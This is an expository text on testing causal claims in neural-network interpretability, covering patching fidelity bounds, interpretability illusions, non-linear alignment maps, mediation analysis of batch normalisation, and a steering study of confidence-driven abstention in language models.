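Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats scores like these as estimates of an average:

θ = average of Y(X, I), with X drawn from the stated inputs and I from the stated interventions

Y is the score on one test and must lie between 0 and 1. For interchange interventions, it can be 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. For activation patching, it is the normalised recovery:

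recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the model's score in that run, such as the logit difference. If the clean run scores 3.5, the corrupted run 0.5 and the patched run 2.75, the recovery is (2.75 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.75. Asiaee counts results below 0 as 0 and results above 1 as 1.

Writing the score as an average makes the researcher name the inputs and interventions, which together define the estimand. It also allows a calculation of how many tests are enough. By Hoeffding's bound, which holds for any scores between 0 and 1, the number of tests needed for a half-width of ε with an error probability of δ is

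n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a half-width of 0.05 at 95% confidence, this is 3.689 / 0.005 = 737.8, so 738 tests are enough. If a researcher tests each of GPT-2's 144 heads and wants 95% confidence that all the intervals are right, dividing δ by 144 raises the number of tests to 1,732 per head.

These numbers are valid only if the researcher fixes them in advance. Someone who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good is more likely to be misled by chance. A confidence sequence solves this by giving an interval after every test, with at least a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true average. The researcher can then stop whenever the lower limit passes a chosen threshold. The simplest version allows an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²) at the nth test, which adds up to δ over all tests. This version requires many tests, because the half-width is still 0.109 after 738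 tests and takes about 4,170 to reach 0.05.

A "betting" version usually needs far fewer scores. A hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and bets against a candidate value for the average, at odds that are fair if the candidate is right. If it is right, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore discard every candidate against which the gambler has reached $20. When the scores vary little, this rules out wrong candidates quickly.

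Asiaee tried both versions on a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST data set and on reduced copies that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test swapped some of the kept units' activations between two images, in both the full network and a reduced one, and checked whether the two networks then predicted the same digit.

| How the reduced network was made | Agreement, 50% chance of swapping each unit | Agreement, 10% chance | Tests to certify 90% agreement at 10% chance, Hoeffding | Same, betting |
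|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 69% | 99% | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merge units | 56% | 98% | 1,219 | 93 |
| Keep units at random | 52% | 95% | 3,549 | 249 |

The same reduced network agrees with the original 99% or 69% of the time, depending on how many units the experimenter swaps. Readers need to know that number to interpret a result such as "99% interchange accuracy."

Asiaee measured how much of GPT-2's indirect-object behaviour returned after restoring circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads. Each circuit recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the behaviour. After 2,000 tests, the confidence interval's half-width was about 0.07 with Hoeffding's bound and 0.005 with the betting method. The betting method needed 357 tests to certify that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 95%, and 840 to certify the same for a circuit of three name-mover heads.

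This high recovery provides little evidence about the three-step algorithm. Name movers write the answer, so restoring their clean activations largely supplies the right name, whatever the earlier heads do. Counting everything above 100% as 100% also hides some of the variation between prompts that was a problem for the original circuit. Asiaee acknowledges that the method makes an estimate reliable but can't show that the chosen score captures the mechanism.

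Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. To avoid biasing the average, Asiaee weights each result by the intervention's probability under the stated distribution divided by its probability under the distribution used for sampling. Targeted sampling made little difference or did worse than ordinary random sampling. Showing that a poor abstraction was below 70% took a median of 118 tests when the sampler learned from earlier failures, compared with 88 for random sampling. Certifying a good one at 90% took 3,800 tests, compared with 1,217. Each median comes from only five runs.

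### Backup components

When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, other heads that do not normally copy the answer to the output began to do so. Because of these "backup name movers", a researcher who judged the name movers by the drop in the model's score would underestimate their contribution. A researcher who ablated only a backup head might conclude that it does nothing.

Ablating an attention head measures its total effect, including the resulting changes in later heads. Path patching keeps the other heads at their original values, so it measures the head's direct effect.

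Another remedy is to ablate components in groups. GPT-2 also contains a block of ordinary neurons in each layer. Removing any one of the blocks after the first left the model good at the task, but removing all of them made the task impossible. Nobody can try every group, since 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Researchers have to group components that plausibly do the same job, such as heads that copy the same name.

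### Activations outside the normal range

A patch can also create a combination of activations that the network never produces by itself. Suppose two activations always lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that exchanging enough coordinates will eventually produce a point outside almost any shape except a box lined up with the axes. It also shows that three common methods, including distributed alignment search, produce such combinations in practice.

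A departure from normal activations is harmless if it lies along a direction that doesn't affect what the later layers compute. Other departures make the intervention fat-handed by triggering a pathway that is inactive in normal use. The output may then match the prediction for the wrong reason, or the patch may change behaviour in a way the test doesn't measure.

Researchers can check for this by comparing patched activations with natural ones, using the spread among natural activations as a baseline. They can also train the alignment map to keep patched activations close to natural ones. When Grant and colleagues did this in a seven-billion-parameter language model, the gap between patched and natural activations shrank and accuracy stayed the same. In small artificial tasks, a variant of the method also made interventions work better on unfamiliar inputs.

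When a moderate change has no effect, it is better to test it in many contexts than to strengthen it in one, although this is when researchers are most tempted to leave the normal range. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) added directions associated with 50 concepts to the activations of four language models. The effect was 84% smaller where the later layers were insensitive to the direction, and 95% smaller where the context made it hard to make the concept's words more likely. In some contexts, adding the direction suppressed the concept. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to words already in the model's top 2.5%. In some models, stronger changes made words outside that group more likely, but the text became less fluent.

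### Patches that join unrelated directions

A patch can produce the predicted output and still be misleading. Suppose a network has two activations. The first is −1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones, but the later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, but would make the verb plural if it were positive. A researcher patches along the diagonal direction (1, 1), moving the singular point (−1, 0) until its position along that direction matches that of the plural point (1, 0). The result is (0, 1). The patch has used the difference in the first activation to make the second positive, which never happens when the network runs normally. The verb becomes plural, so the researcher could wrongly conclude that the network uses the diagonal to carry the subject's number to the verb.

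Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Wu and colleagues replied that a patch which partly uses an ignored direction isn't necessarily wrong, because a genuine representation need not exactly match what later layers read. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that the problem can arise without ignored directions. If one direction separates two kinds of input and another steers the output, a linear map can often combine them, even when the network uses each for a different purpose. They prove this under conditions on how well separated the inputs are, and the conditions are stricter when the map is a rotation.

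Their first demonstration used a deliberately absurd rule, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They trained a map on a small language model, Pythia-1B, to make its verbs follow this rule. Neither English nor the model normally follows it, but changing the supposed feature strongly shifted the verbs.

The second demonstration tests the plausible belief that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers by computing whether to carry a one. If so, inserting "no carry" into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map found a two-dimensional subspace where the intervention produced the predicted answers. When the researchers ablated that subspace, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. If the model had relied on the subspace for carrying, ablating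 it should have caused many errors, although backup components could have compensated. The researchers could also make the carry signal change answers by amounts other than 10, which a genuine carry would not do.

Sutter and colleagues also move the activations to many points in the subspace and record the output at each. They tested one genuine feature, the grammatical number of the subject, which controls the number of the verb. Natural singular prompts lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural prompts lay in the region that produces plural verbs. In the misleading cases, both kinds of prompt lay where the patch had no effect, and the output changed only in a direction perpendicular to the one separating them. Researchers can also try to fit an absurd algorithm using the same kind of map. If the absurd algorithm fits, a high score for the plausible one is weak evidence.

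### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be a rotation or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it, given four assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer. For each possible output, every layer must have some activation that leads to it. And the network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

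This is because activations that differ for every input contain all the information about the input. A flexible enough map can use them to compute the algorithm's answer, and then choose activations that make the network output that answer without computing it.

The experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. With a non-linear map, the indirect-object task reached 100% interchange accuracy on Pythia models with random, untrained parameters. The map also succeeded on trained models too small to have learned the task. With linear maps, interchange accuracy followed the model's task performance much more closely as training progressed. In another task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the relevant variables appeared easy to change in early layers and hard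 to change in the third, but this difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

One reply is that a perfect map may exist without anyone being able to learn it. A third algorithm for the small network stayed near chance, 50%, even with non-linear maps. The maps may also fail on new inputs. Accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the maps on different names in the indirect-object task.

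*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) builds on this. It accepts that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if any such map exists, because the map lets us control the network as the algorithm describes. But a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, "same" or "different". If the child does this by comparing the two relations, the child should also be able to do it with pairs of arrows. An arbitrary map gives no reason to expect a network to generalize in this way, but a map that follows how the network stores information might.

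This reply doesn't refute the theorem, but it shows how to evaluate a map. The researcher should choose the kind of map before seeing the results, test it on inputs unlike those used to train it, and fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores as highly, the result isn't evidence of what the network learned. Restricting the map to linear functions helps but isn't enough, as the carry example shows.

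### Several algorithms for one network

Even with a restricted map, more than one algorithm may fit a network. Sometimes this is harmless because one description is less detailed than the other. For example, an algorithm that compares the first pair of objects and does everything else in one step is compatible with one that compares both pairs separately.

Algorithms that contradict each other are a bigger problem. The best remedy is to find an intervention for which they predict different outputs, like the one that distinguished x + y from y + z. If no feasible intervention distinguishes them, the researcher should report all the algorithms that passed.

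Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models use the same algorithm without having to say which algorithm it is. They create variants of a model by altering components that don't affect its behaviour, so the variants should still use its algorithm. They then check whether the model's activations are more similar to its variants' activations than to the other model's. If they aren't, the two models probably share an algorithm.

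The first test used networks built to use one of six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. On a scale from 0 to 1, networks with the same algorithm scored high. Networks that sorted the list with different algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, but 0.01 with networks that counted duplicates. The indirect-object task compared models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. The average was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between them. Earlier circuit studies had also found that the two families solve the task differently, so the GPT-2 circuit is a poor guide to Pythia. A small Pythia model may be a good guide to a larger one, which would greatly reduce the computation needed to test explanations of large models.

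The method still requires knowing which components don't matter, and researchers usually find that out by ablation. If they mistake a backup component for an irrelevant one, some of the variants may not use the original algorithm.

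## Testing what carries an effect from cause to outcome

Experts often agree that a technique works but disagree about why. An engineer can test the belief that batch normalisation speeds up the training of a neural network by training the network with and without it. But this experiment can't test the belief that batch normalisation works through a particular mediator, such as steadier inputs to each layer, because training would be faster whatever the mediator was.

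### Total, direct and indirect effects

In an earlier invented example, longer reasoning helped only by giving the model room to check its work. Suppose now that longer reasoning also helps in other ways, and that checking is more useful when the reasoning is long. The model still checks 70% of its long answers and 20% of its short ones. A coin toss decides the length of the reasoning, and nothing else affects both checking and accuracy.

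| | Not checked | Checked |
|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 50% right | 60% right |
| Long reasoning | 55% right | 80% right |

Let X be the length (0 for short, 1 for long), M whether the model checks, and Y whether the answer is right. M(1) is the value of M when we set the length to long. Y(1, m) is the value of Y when we set the length to long and checking to m. E is the average over questions.

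| Effect | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total | E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] | 72.5 − 52 = 20.5 points |
| Controlled direct | E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)] | 5 points if the model never checks, 20 if it always does |
| Natural direct | E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)] | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 points |
| Natural indirect | E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0)] | (0.7 − 0.2) × (60 − 50) = 5 points |

The natural direct effect is the gain from long reasoning if the model checked only the answers it would have checked with short reasoning. The natural indirect effect is the gain from keeping the reasoning short but checking as often as the model does with long reasoning. An engineer who wants to save tokens by prompting for more checks instead of longer reasoning needs to know the indirect effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first published in 2001) gives a medical example where the direct effect matters.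 A drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. A manufacturer planning to eliminate the headaches needs to know how well the drug would work if patients took only the aspirin they would take without the drug.

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to 13 points, but the total effect is 20.5. The sum falls short because checking adds 25 points in long answers and only 10 in short ones, and neither natural effect includes this extra benefit. Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. Here, the reverse change keeps the reasoning long but lowers the rate of checking to its short-reasoning level. This lowers the outcome by 12.5 points, so the total is 8 − (−12.5) = 20.5. Checking therefore carries 24% of the effect if we start from short reasoning and 61% if we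 start from long. A single "share mediated" is well defined only if the mediator has the same effect on the outcome under both values of the cause.

Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect doesn't solve this. The difference would be either 15.5 or 0.5 points, and *Average Controlled and Average Natural Micro Direct Effects in Summary Causal Graphs* (2024) warns that it is not generally an indirect effect.

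### Batch normalisation and steady inputs

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in *Batch Normalization* (2015). For each activation, the method subtracts the average over the current batch of training examples and divides by the standard deviation. It then applies a scale γ and a shift β, which the network learns:

output = γ × (x − batch mean) / (batch standard deviation) + β

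With batch normalization, Ioffe and Szegedy matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier in 7% of the training steps. They credited a reduction in "internal covariate shift", the change in the distribution of activations as the network's parameters change during training. As the earlier layers learn, the later ones receive different inputs and have to readjust.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested this explanation by keeping the normalisation but making the inputs to each layer unsteady. They trained three versions of a standard image classifier: one without normalisation, one with normalisation, and one with normalisation followed by random noise. At every training step, the noise gave each unit a new average shift between −0.5 and 0.5 and a new scale between 1 and 1.25, with small differences between examples. This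 made the inputs to each layer less steady than in the network without normalisation.

The noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalised one, and both did much better than the network without normalisation. With normalisation in place, steadiness made almost no difference, so it can't explain most of normalisation's benefit.

Santurkar and colleagues also examined the first link in the chain, from normalisation to steadiness. They used a second measure, based on the gradient, which tells the training algorithm how to change the parameters:

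shift in a layer = size of (G − G′)

The shift is the difference between G, the gradient for that layer's parameters, and G′, the same gradient after the earlier layers have been updated. Networks with batch normalisation had at least as much shift as networks without it. A 25-layer network without the usual non-linear steps had almost no shift when trained without normalisation. When normalisation was added, G and G′ were nearly uncorrelated, but training still went better. If normalisation doesn't reduce the shift, then reducing the shift can't be how it improves training.

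These results refute the claim that batch normalisation needs steady averages and spreads to work, at least in the networks tested, but they don't show that steadiness never matters. The same noise stopped the network without normalisation from training at all, so steadiness may have a different effect with and without normalisation, just as the mediator's effect depended on the cause in the checking example. Nobody measured what steadiness alone would do for a network without normalisation.

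Normalisation might also protect a network from unsteady inputs without making them steady. The noise shifted most examples in a batch by similar amounts, and the next normalisation layer subtracts the batch average, which could remove much of that shift. A defender of the original belief could also object that random noise averages out over many steps, whereas the changes Ioffe and Szegedy described might accumulate in one direction. This objection applies less to the gradient measure, which captures changes that training itself produced. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) argues that the method's success can be explained without covariate shift, but adds that the idea is defined too vaguely to falsify easily.

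### The rival explanation

Santurkar and colleagues propose that batch normalisation smooths the loss landscape, meaning that the error and its gradient change less abruptly as the parameters change. The gradient then stays reliable over a longer distance, so training can take larger steps. They found that, early in training, the amount the gradient changed along a step differed by nearly two orders of magnitude between networks with and without batch normalisation.

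They also prove a bound for a network with one added normalisation layer:

‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) × (‖g‖² − ⟨1, g⟩²/m − ⟨g, ŷ⟩²/m)

Here g and ĝ are the gradients with respect to one unit's outputs, without and with normalisation. The batch has m examples, σ is the standard deviation of the unit's outputs, and ŷ is the list of normalised outputs. The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists item by item and adding the results. The first subtracted term removes the part of the gradient that would move every output in the batch by the same amount, and the second removes the part that would stretch them. Neither term can be negative, so the gradient shrinks unless γ is large compared with σ.

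Three other ways of normalising gave a similarly smooth landscape and similar performance, even though they made the distributions shift more than in an unnormalised network. This is further evidence against the steadiness explanation and fits the smoothness one. But Santurkar and colleagues measured smoothness without setting it independently. To give smoothness the test that steadiness failed, they would have to keep the normalisation, make the landscape rough again, and see whether training slowed down. Until somebody does this, smoothness could be partly a by-product of whatever speeds up training, although the theory gives a good reason to think it helps.

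The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that covariate shift "seems not to be a valid explanation" for why batch normalisation helps, and calls smoothing the intuitive one. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes work by other researchers who removed the normalisation altogether. Their networks performed about as well after a change to the starting parameters or to the connections that carry a layer's input past the layer.

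More recent work concerns transformers, the networks behind most language models, which usually normalise across the activations of a single example instead of across a batch. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaces each normalisation layer with

DyT(x) = γ × tanh(αx) + β

where the network learns α, γ and β. The tanh function squashes extreme values, and the layer computes no averages or standard deviations. *SCALAR* (2025) reports that such networks match or beat normalised ones, and takes this as a sign that the main benefit may come from the squashing. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) searched for a better function and found one, called Derf, that outperformed both DyT and the usual normalisation layers on tasks involving images, speech and DNA. The gain seems to come mostly from better performance on new data, not a closer fit to the training data, so it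 says little about training speed.

Some networks train well without normalisation, so it is not necessary for good training. But this doesn't explain how batch normalisation helps the networks that use it, because two techniques can have the same result for different reasons.

### Does confidence make a language model abstain?

A language model that is allowed to decline a question tends to do so when its confidence is low. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether low confidence causes models to abstain. They first gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability of the chosen answer, adjusted to match how often such answers were right. They then asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. For GPT-4o, each increase of 0.1 in the earlier confidence was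 associated with a drop of about 12 percentage points in the abstention rate. Confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did.

That result is an association, so they also intervened on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, by steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers (a vector) to its activations:

1. Take questions that the model answered correctly, and rank them by the gap between its confidence in the best answer and its confidence in abstaining.
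2. Choose 25 questions with a large gap and 25 with a small one, balanced for the position of the chosen answer.
3. Average the activations in each group at the last token of the prompt, and subtract the small-gap average from the large-gap average.
4. Scale the resulting vector to 3% of the usual size of the activations, multiply it by a strength between 0.5 and 2, and add or subtract it while the model processes 500 other questions.

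Without steering, the model abstained on about 28% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised abstention to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, averaged over layers 30 to 40. Accuracy on answered questions fell from 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme, so the extra answers were somewhat less reliable.

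Kumaran and colleagues then divided the effect between two mediators. The first was the shift in confidence, meaning the change in the model's confidence in its best answer minus the change in its confidence in abstaining. The second was a shift in policy. To measure it, they fitted curves relating confidence to abstention with and without steering, and calculated how far apart the curves were at each answer's level of confidence.

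| Path from steering to abstention | Effect in log odds | Reported share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Through the shift in confidence | 0.11 × −5.15, about −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Through the shift in policy | −0.0038 × 56.6, about −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Direct | −0.32 | |
| Total | −0.82 | |

For each mediator, the first number is the effect of one unit of steering on the mediator, and the second is the mediator's effect on abstention. With a total of −0.82, each unit of steering multiplies the odds of abstaining by e^−0.82, or 0.44. Over the four units between the extremes, the odds fall by a factor of about 26, which matches the drop in abstention from 66.5% to 7.0%.

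### Why the parts do not add up

The three parts add up to −1.09, but the total effect is −0.82. The two reported shares sum to 93.3%, and the direct effect is another 39% of the total by the same calculation, so the three shares sum to about 132%.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the logit scale, which measures effects as changes in the logarithm of the odds. In an invented example, a model abstains on 90% of obscure questions and 50% of familiar ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Steering divides the odds of abstaining by nine for both kinds, so the rates fall to 50% and 10%. Over all the questions, abstention falls from 70% to 30%, which divides the odds by only 5.4. On the logit scale, the effect is therefore −2.20 within each kind but −1.69 overall, even though there is no confounding.

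The same thing happens when an analyst adds mediators to a logistic regression. The total of −0.82 comes from a regression on steering alone, while the parts come from one that also includes the mediators, so the total and the parts are on different scales. Dividing each part by their sum would give about 50% for confidence, 20% for policy and 29% for the direct effect, so confidence would still be the largest but look less dominant. Reporting natural effects as differences in the abstention rate would be clearer, because Pearl's equation for the total then holds exactly.

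### Common causes of the mediator and the outcome

The total effect is well supported, because the experimenters chose the steering and tried every strength on every question. Working out how much of that effect passes through the model's confidence requires further support, because they only recorded how confidence changed and didn't set it themselves.

Psychologists have long had trouble testing what carries an effect from cause to outcome. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) discusses an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One presented the rally as a matter of free speech, the other as a threat to public order. The second report made students value public order more and seemed to make them less tolerant of the Klan. But a student's politics could affect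 both attitudes, even when the news report is chosen at random.

To divide the effect, an analyst has to assume that nothing confounds the cause, and that nothing confounds the mediator and the outcome once the cause is fixed. Randomising the cause guarantees the first assumption, but *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) notes that it can't guarantee the second. Without the second assumption, an experiment with a binary mediator and outcome can't even establish whether the indirect effect is positive or negative, according to *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013).

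In the abstention study, steering itself could change the common cause. Suppose that steering makes Gemma less cautious, and that caution affects both confidence and abstention, but confidence has no effect on abstention. As an invented example, say the model is cautious on 80% of questions without steering and 20% with it. When it is cautious, its confidence is low and it abstains on 60% of questions. Otherwise, its confidence is high and it abstains on 10%. Steering then cuts abstention from 50% to 20%, and a mediation analysis would attribute the whole effect to confidence, even though changing confidence alone would not change abstention.

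Kumaran and colleagues compared each question with itself, which removes stable differences between questions. They also adjusted for difficulty, and the share of the effect carried by confidence was 71.0%, or 70.5% when difficulty was measured from Gemma's own answers. Neither step accounts for a common cause like caution. Measuring caution wouldn't be enough, because the standard formulas can't adjust for a common cause that the treatment affects. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto recommend a sensitivity analysis for hidden common causes that precede the treatment.

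A more serious weakness is how the study measures its mediators. Gemma always picked the most probable of the five options, and the confidence figures come from those same probabilities. Before steering, its average confidence was 0.37 in the best answer and 0.25 in abstaining. On a question with those figures, the model will abstain whenever the shift in confidence is below −0.12, because option 5 is then the most probable. Any vector that changed the model's choice, even one that only made the digit 5 more likely, would therefore change this mediator too. The policy mediator has a similar problem because it comes from curves fitted to the choices it is supposed to explain. The 67.1% is therefore weak evidence that the model uses its confidence to decide whether to abstain.

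This problem doesn't affect the confidence recorded before abstention was an option, or the confidence the models stated when researchers asked for it in a separate run. Stated confidence also helped to predict abstention in all four models tested, but both results are associations.

### Setting the mediator as well

Setting the mediator at random removes the confounding between it and the outcome. Kumaran and colleagues did something close to this for policy by telling models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated level, and varying that level from 0 to 100%. The models abstained more as the level rose, so the policy affects abstention. For Gemma, however, they tried 20 wordings and used the one that worked best at the top level, which may exaggerate the effect.

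Showing that the cause affects the mediator and that the mediator affects the outcome is still not enough to establish the indirect effect, which is the effect that passes through the mediator. Imai (2022), in *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms*, gives a numerical example in which both effects average +0.2 but the indirect effect is −0.2. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 20 of them, long reasoning makes the model check an answer it would otherwise have left alone, and checking turns a right answer into a wrong one. On another 40, checking would turn a wrong answer into a right one, but the length of the reasoning doesn't affect whether the model checks. On the remaining 40, length doesn't affect checking, and checking doesn't affect accuracy. Long reasoning then raises the rate of checking by 20 percentage points, and checking every answer instead of none raises accuracy by 20 points,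 but the checking that long reasoning causes lowers accuracy by 20 points.

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto propose two designs that use more of the available information. In the parallel design, one group of subjects gets a random value of the cause, and another gets random values of both the cause and the mediator. This design gives the indirect effect if the mediator's effect on each subject is the same for every value of the cause. The checking example violates that assumption. In the crossover design, each subject goes through the experiment twice. The second time, the cause is switched to its opposite value and the mediator is held at the value it took the first time.

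The crossover design requires that the first round doesn't affect the second. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) calls this a strong assumption for people answering a series of survey tasks, and suggests interviewing them again weeks later. A language model can start every run from the same state, so an experimenter could use activation patching to measure both natural effects on a single question:

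1. Run the question without steering, and save the activations that represent confidence.
2. Run it with steering, and save the same activations.
3. Run it with steering again, but put back the activations from step 1. The difference from step 1 is the natural direct effect.
4. Run it without steering, but insert the activations from step 2. The difference from step 1 is the natural indirect effect.

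The right activations to patch are hard to find. If the experimenter patched the final probabilities, step 4 would always reproduce the whole effect, for the same reason that the measured mediator predicts the choice so well. The patch has to come earlier, after steering enters the network but before the model's choice is determined. Layer 37 is a candidate, because a simple probe there explained 58% of the variation in confidence and 39% in stated confidence. The patched activations must also represent confidence and nothing else that affects abstention, and they must work the same way as naturally occurring ones.

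When researchers can't set a mediator precisely, *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) suggests randomising something that tends to change it. The randomised factor then serves as an instrument for the mediator. Telling a model "you are usually right about this topic" might raise its confidence, for example, but this prompt would fail as an instrument if it also discouraged abstention directly.

### Controls for a steering experiment

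Steering may be fat-handed, meaning that it affects abstention by a route other than confidence. The vector in the abstention study came from questions that differed in both kinds of confidence. Average confidence in abstaining was 0.12 in the large-gap group and 0.27 in the small-gap group, so the vector may partly represent a tendency to choose option 5, the abstention option. One control would be to move abstention to option 1 for half of the questions. If the vector represents confidence, steering towards high confidence should still reduce abstention, but if the vector acts on the digit, steering should mainly make option 5 less likely.

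Another control would be to build the vector from the original four-option questions, where the model couldn't abstain. Experimenters could also apply the existing vector to those questions and check whether it raises the model's confidence in its answers, including the confidence the model states in a separate run. This would measure the mediator separately from the choice it is meant to explain.

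Like training experiments, steering experiments need a placebo, because adding any vector disturbs the network. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that a drug trial with a placebo can isolate the part of the drug's effect that doesn't depend on patients' expectations, without measuring those expectations. The method fails if side effects reveal who got the real drug.

For steering, the simplest placebo is a random vector of the same size. It may be too weak, since Shafran and Geva found that steering has much less effect along directions to which the later layers are insensitive. A better placebo would be a vector built in the same way from a contrast unrelated to confidence, such as sport questions versus science questions, and scaled to change the later layers as much as the confidence vector does. If both vectors changed abstention equally, the experiment would give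 no reason to think that confidence in particular affects abstention.

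## Judging whether the evidence supports the causal claim

Most people who read that a vector "represents" confidence, or that a component "controls" refusals, will never rerun the experiment, but they can check whether the claim is stronger than the experiment could support and whether the result should hold in other settings.

### What each kind of evidence permits

Joshi and colleagues use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests to show what a researcher may claim from a study at each of Pearl's three levels.

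| Study | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from the activations in one layer | "We can decode refusal from this layer" | "The model represents refusal here" or "this layer computes refusal" |
| Changing those activations changes how often the model refuses | "Intervening here changes refusal under the conditions tested" | "This is *the* refusal mechanism" or "this will work on new jailbreaks" |
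| For one harmful request that the model answered, a certain change would have produced a refusal | "This change would have caused a refusal in this run" | "The same change would work on other requests" |

(A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's refusals.)

A probe can predict a model's refusals from a layer that contributes nothing to them, because the layer and the refusals share a common cause. For example, an earlier layer might encode that a request mentions weapons, and this could affect both the refusal and the layer under study. Some probes also score well on labels assigned at random, so a probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with accuracy on random labels.

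Even after an intervention, a claim to have found "the" component that causes a behavior needs scrutiny. Activation patching can show that a component is enough to restore refusals, and ablation tests whether the model needs it. A careful study uses both methods, but even then a second component might do the same job, as the backup heads in GPT-2 did.

Joshi and colleagues consider claims about single prompts largely unverifiable, because they require a model of everything that would have stayed the same. That seems too strict for the simplest case, because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt without random sampling and change a single activation. Claims about concepts are harder to verify, such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful", because the experimenter has to show that the changed activation represents recognising harm. Pushing activations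 strongly enough towards refusal might make the model refuse even to give a cake recipe, so a refusal produced this way would not explain why a jailbreak worked.

Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 classify 186 claims from 50 papers about the internals of models to find out how often the wording implies more than the evidence supports. In 53.5% of the claims it could score, a reader could interpret the wording as a claim that needs stronger evidence than the method provides. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the mismatch.

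That percentage is a rough guide. When seven language models classified the same claims from fixed instructions, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%, with Opus 4.5 itself at 42%. Much depends on how words such as "encodes" are interpreted. Under the study's instructions, "the model encodes X" is a counterfactual claim, but in Joshi and colleagues' checklist for researchers it is an association. Since specialists disagree about what the word means, a reader should replace it with the result it describes, such as "a probe predicted X with 92% accuracy".

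### Assumptions that papers leave out

Even modest wording rests on assumptions that connect the experiment to the claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined whether researchers state them. Their main complaint is that papers report a validation score, which measures how well a method did on its own test, as if it established the cause. Their examples include these:

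| Method | Score that researchers report | Assumption that the score does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in the output | The patch works only through the supposed pathway |
| Steering with a sparse autoencoder | Change in behaviour | The features are the model's own basic units |
| Causal abstraction | Interchange accuracy | The search found a real match and not an artefact |
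| Probing with ablation | Drop in performance | The ablation removed all the information about the concept, and only a small part of the network held it |

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Leask and colleagues, cited by Lin and Liu, found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one. This casts doubt on the assumption that the features are the model's basic units, but steering the model with one of them could still change its behaviour.

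Lin and Liu first audited ten papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions in passing. None tested whether an assumption was false, but three did a partial sensitivity analysis. Five fully treated a validation score as causal support, and three did so in part. The two that distinguished validation scores from causal support were both about how such scores can mislead.

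Two people then coded another 30 papers and again found no section on identification assumptions. Of the 30 papers, 19 or 26 used a validation score as evidence for a causal claim, depending on how disagreements between the coders were resolved.

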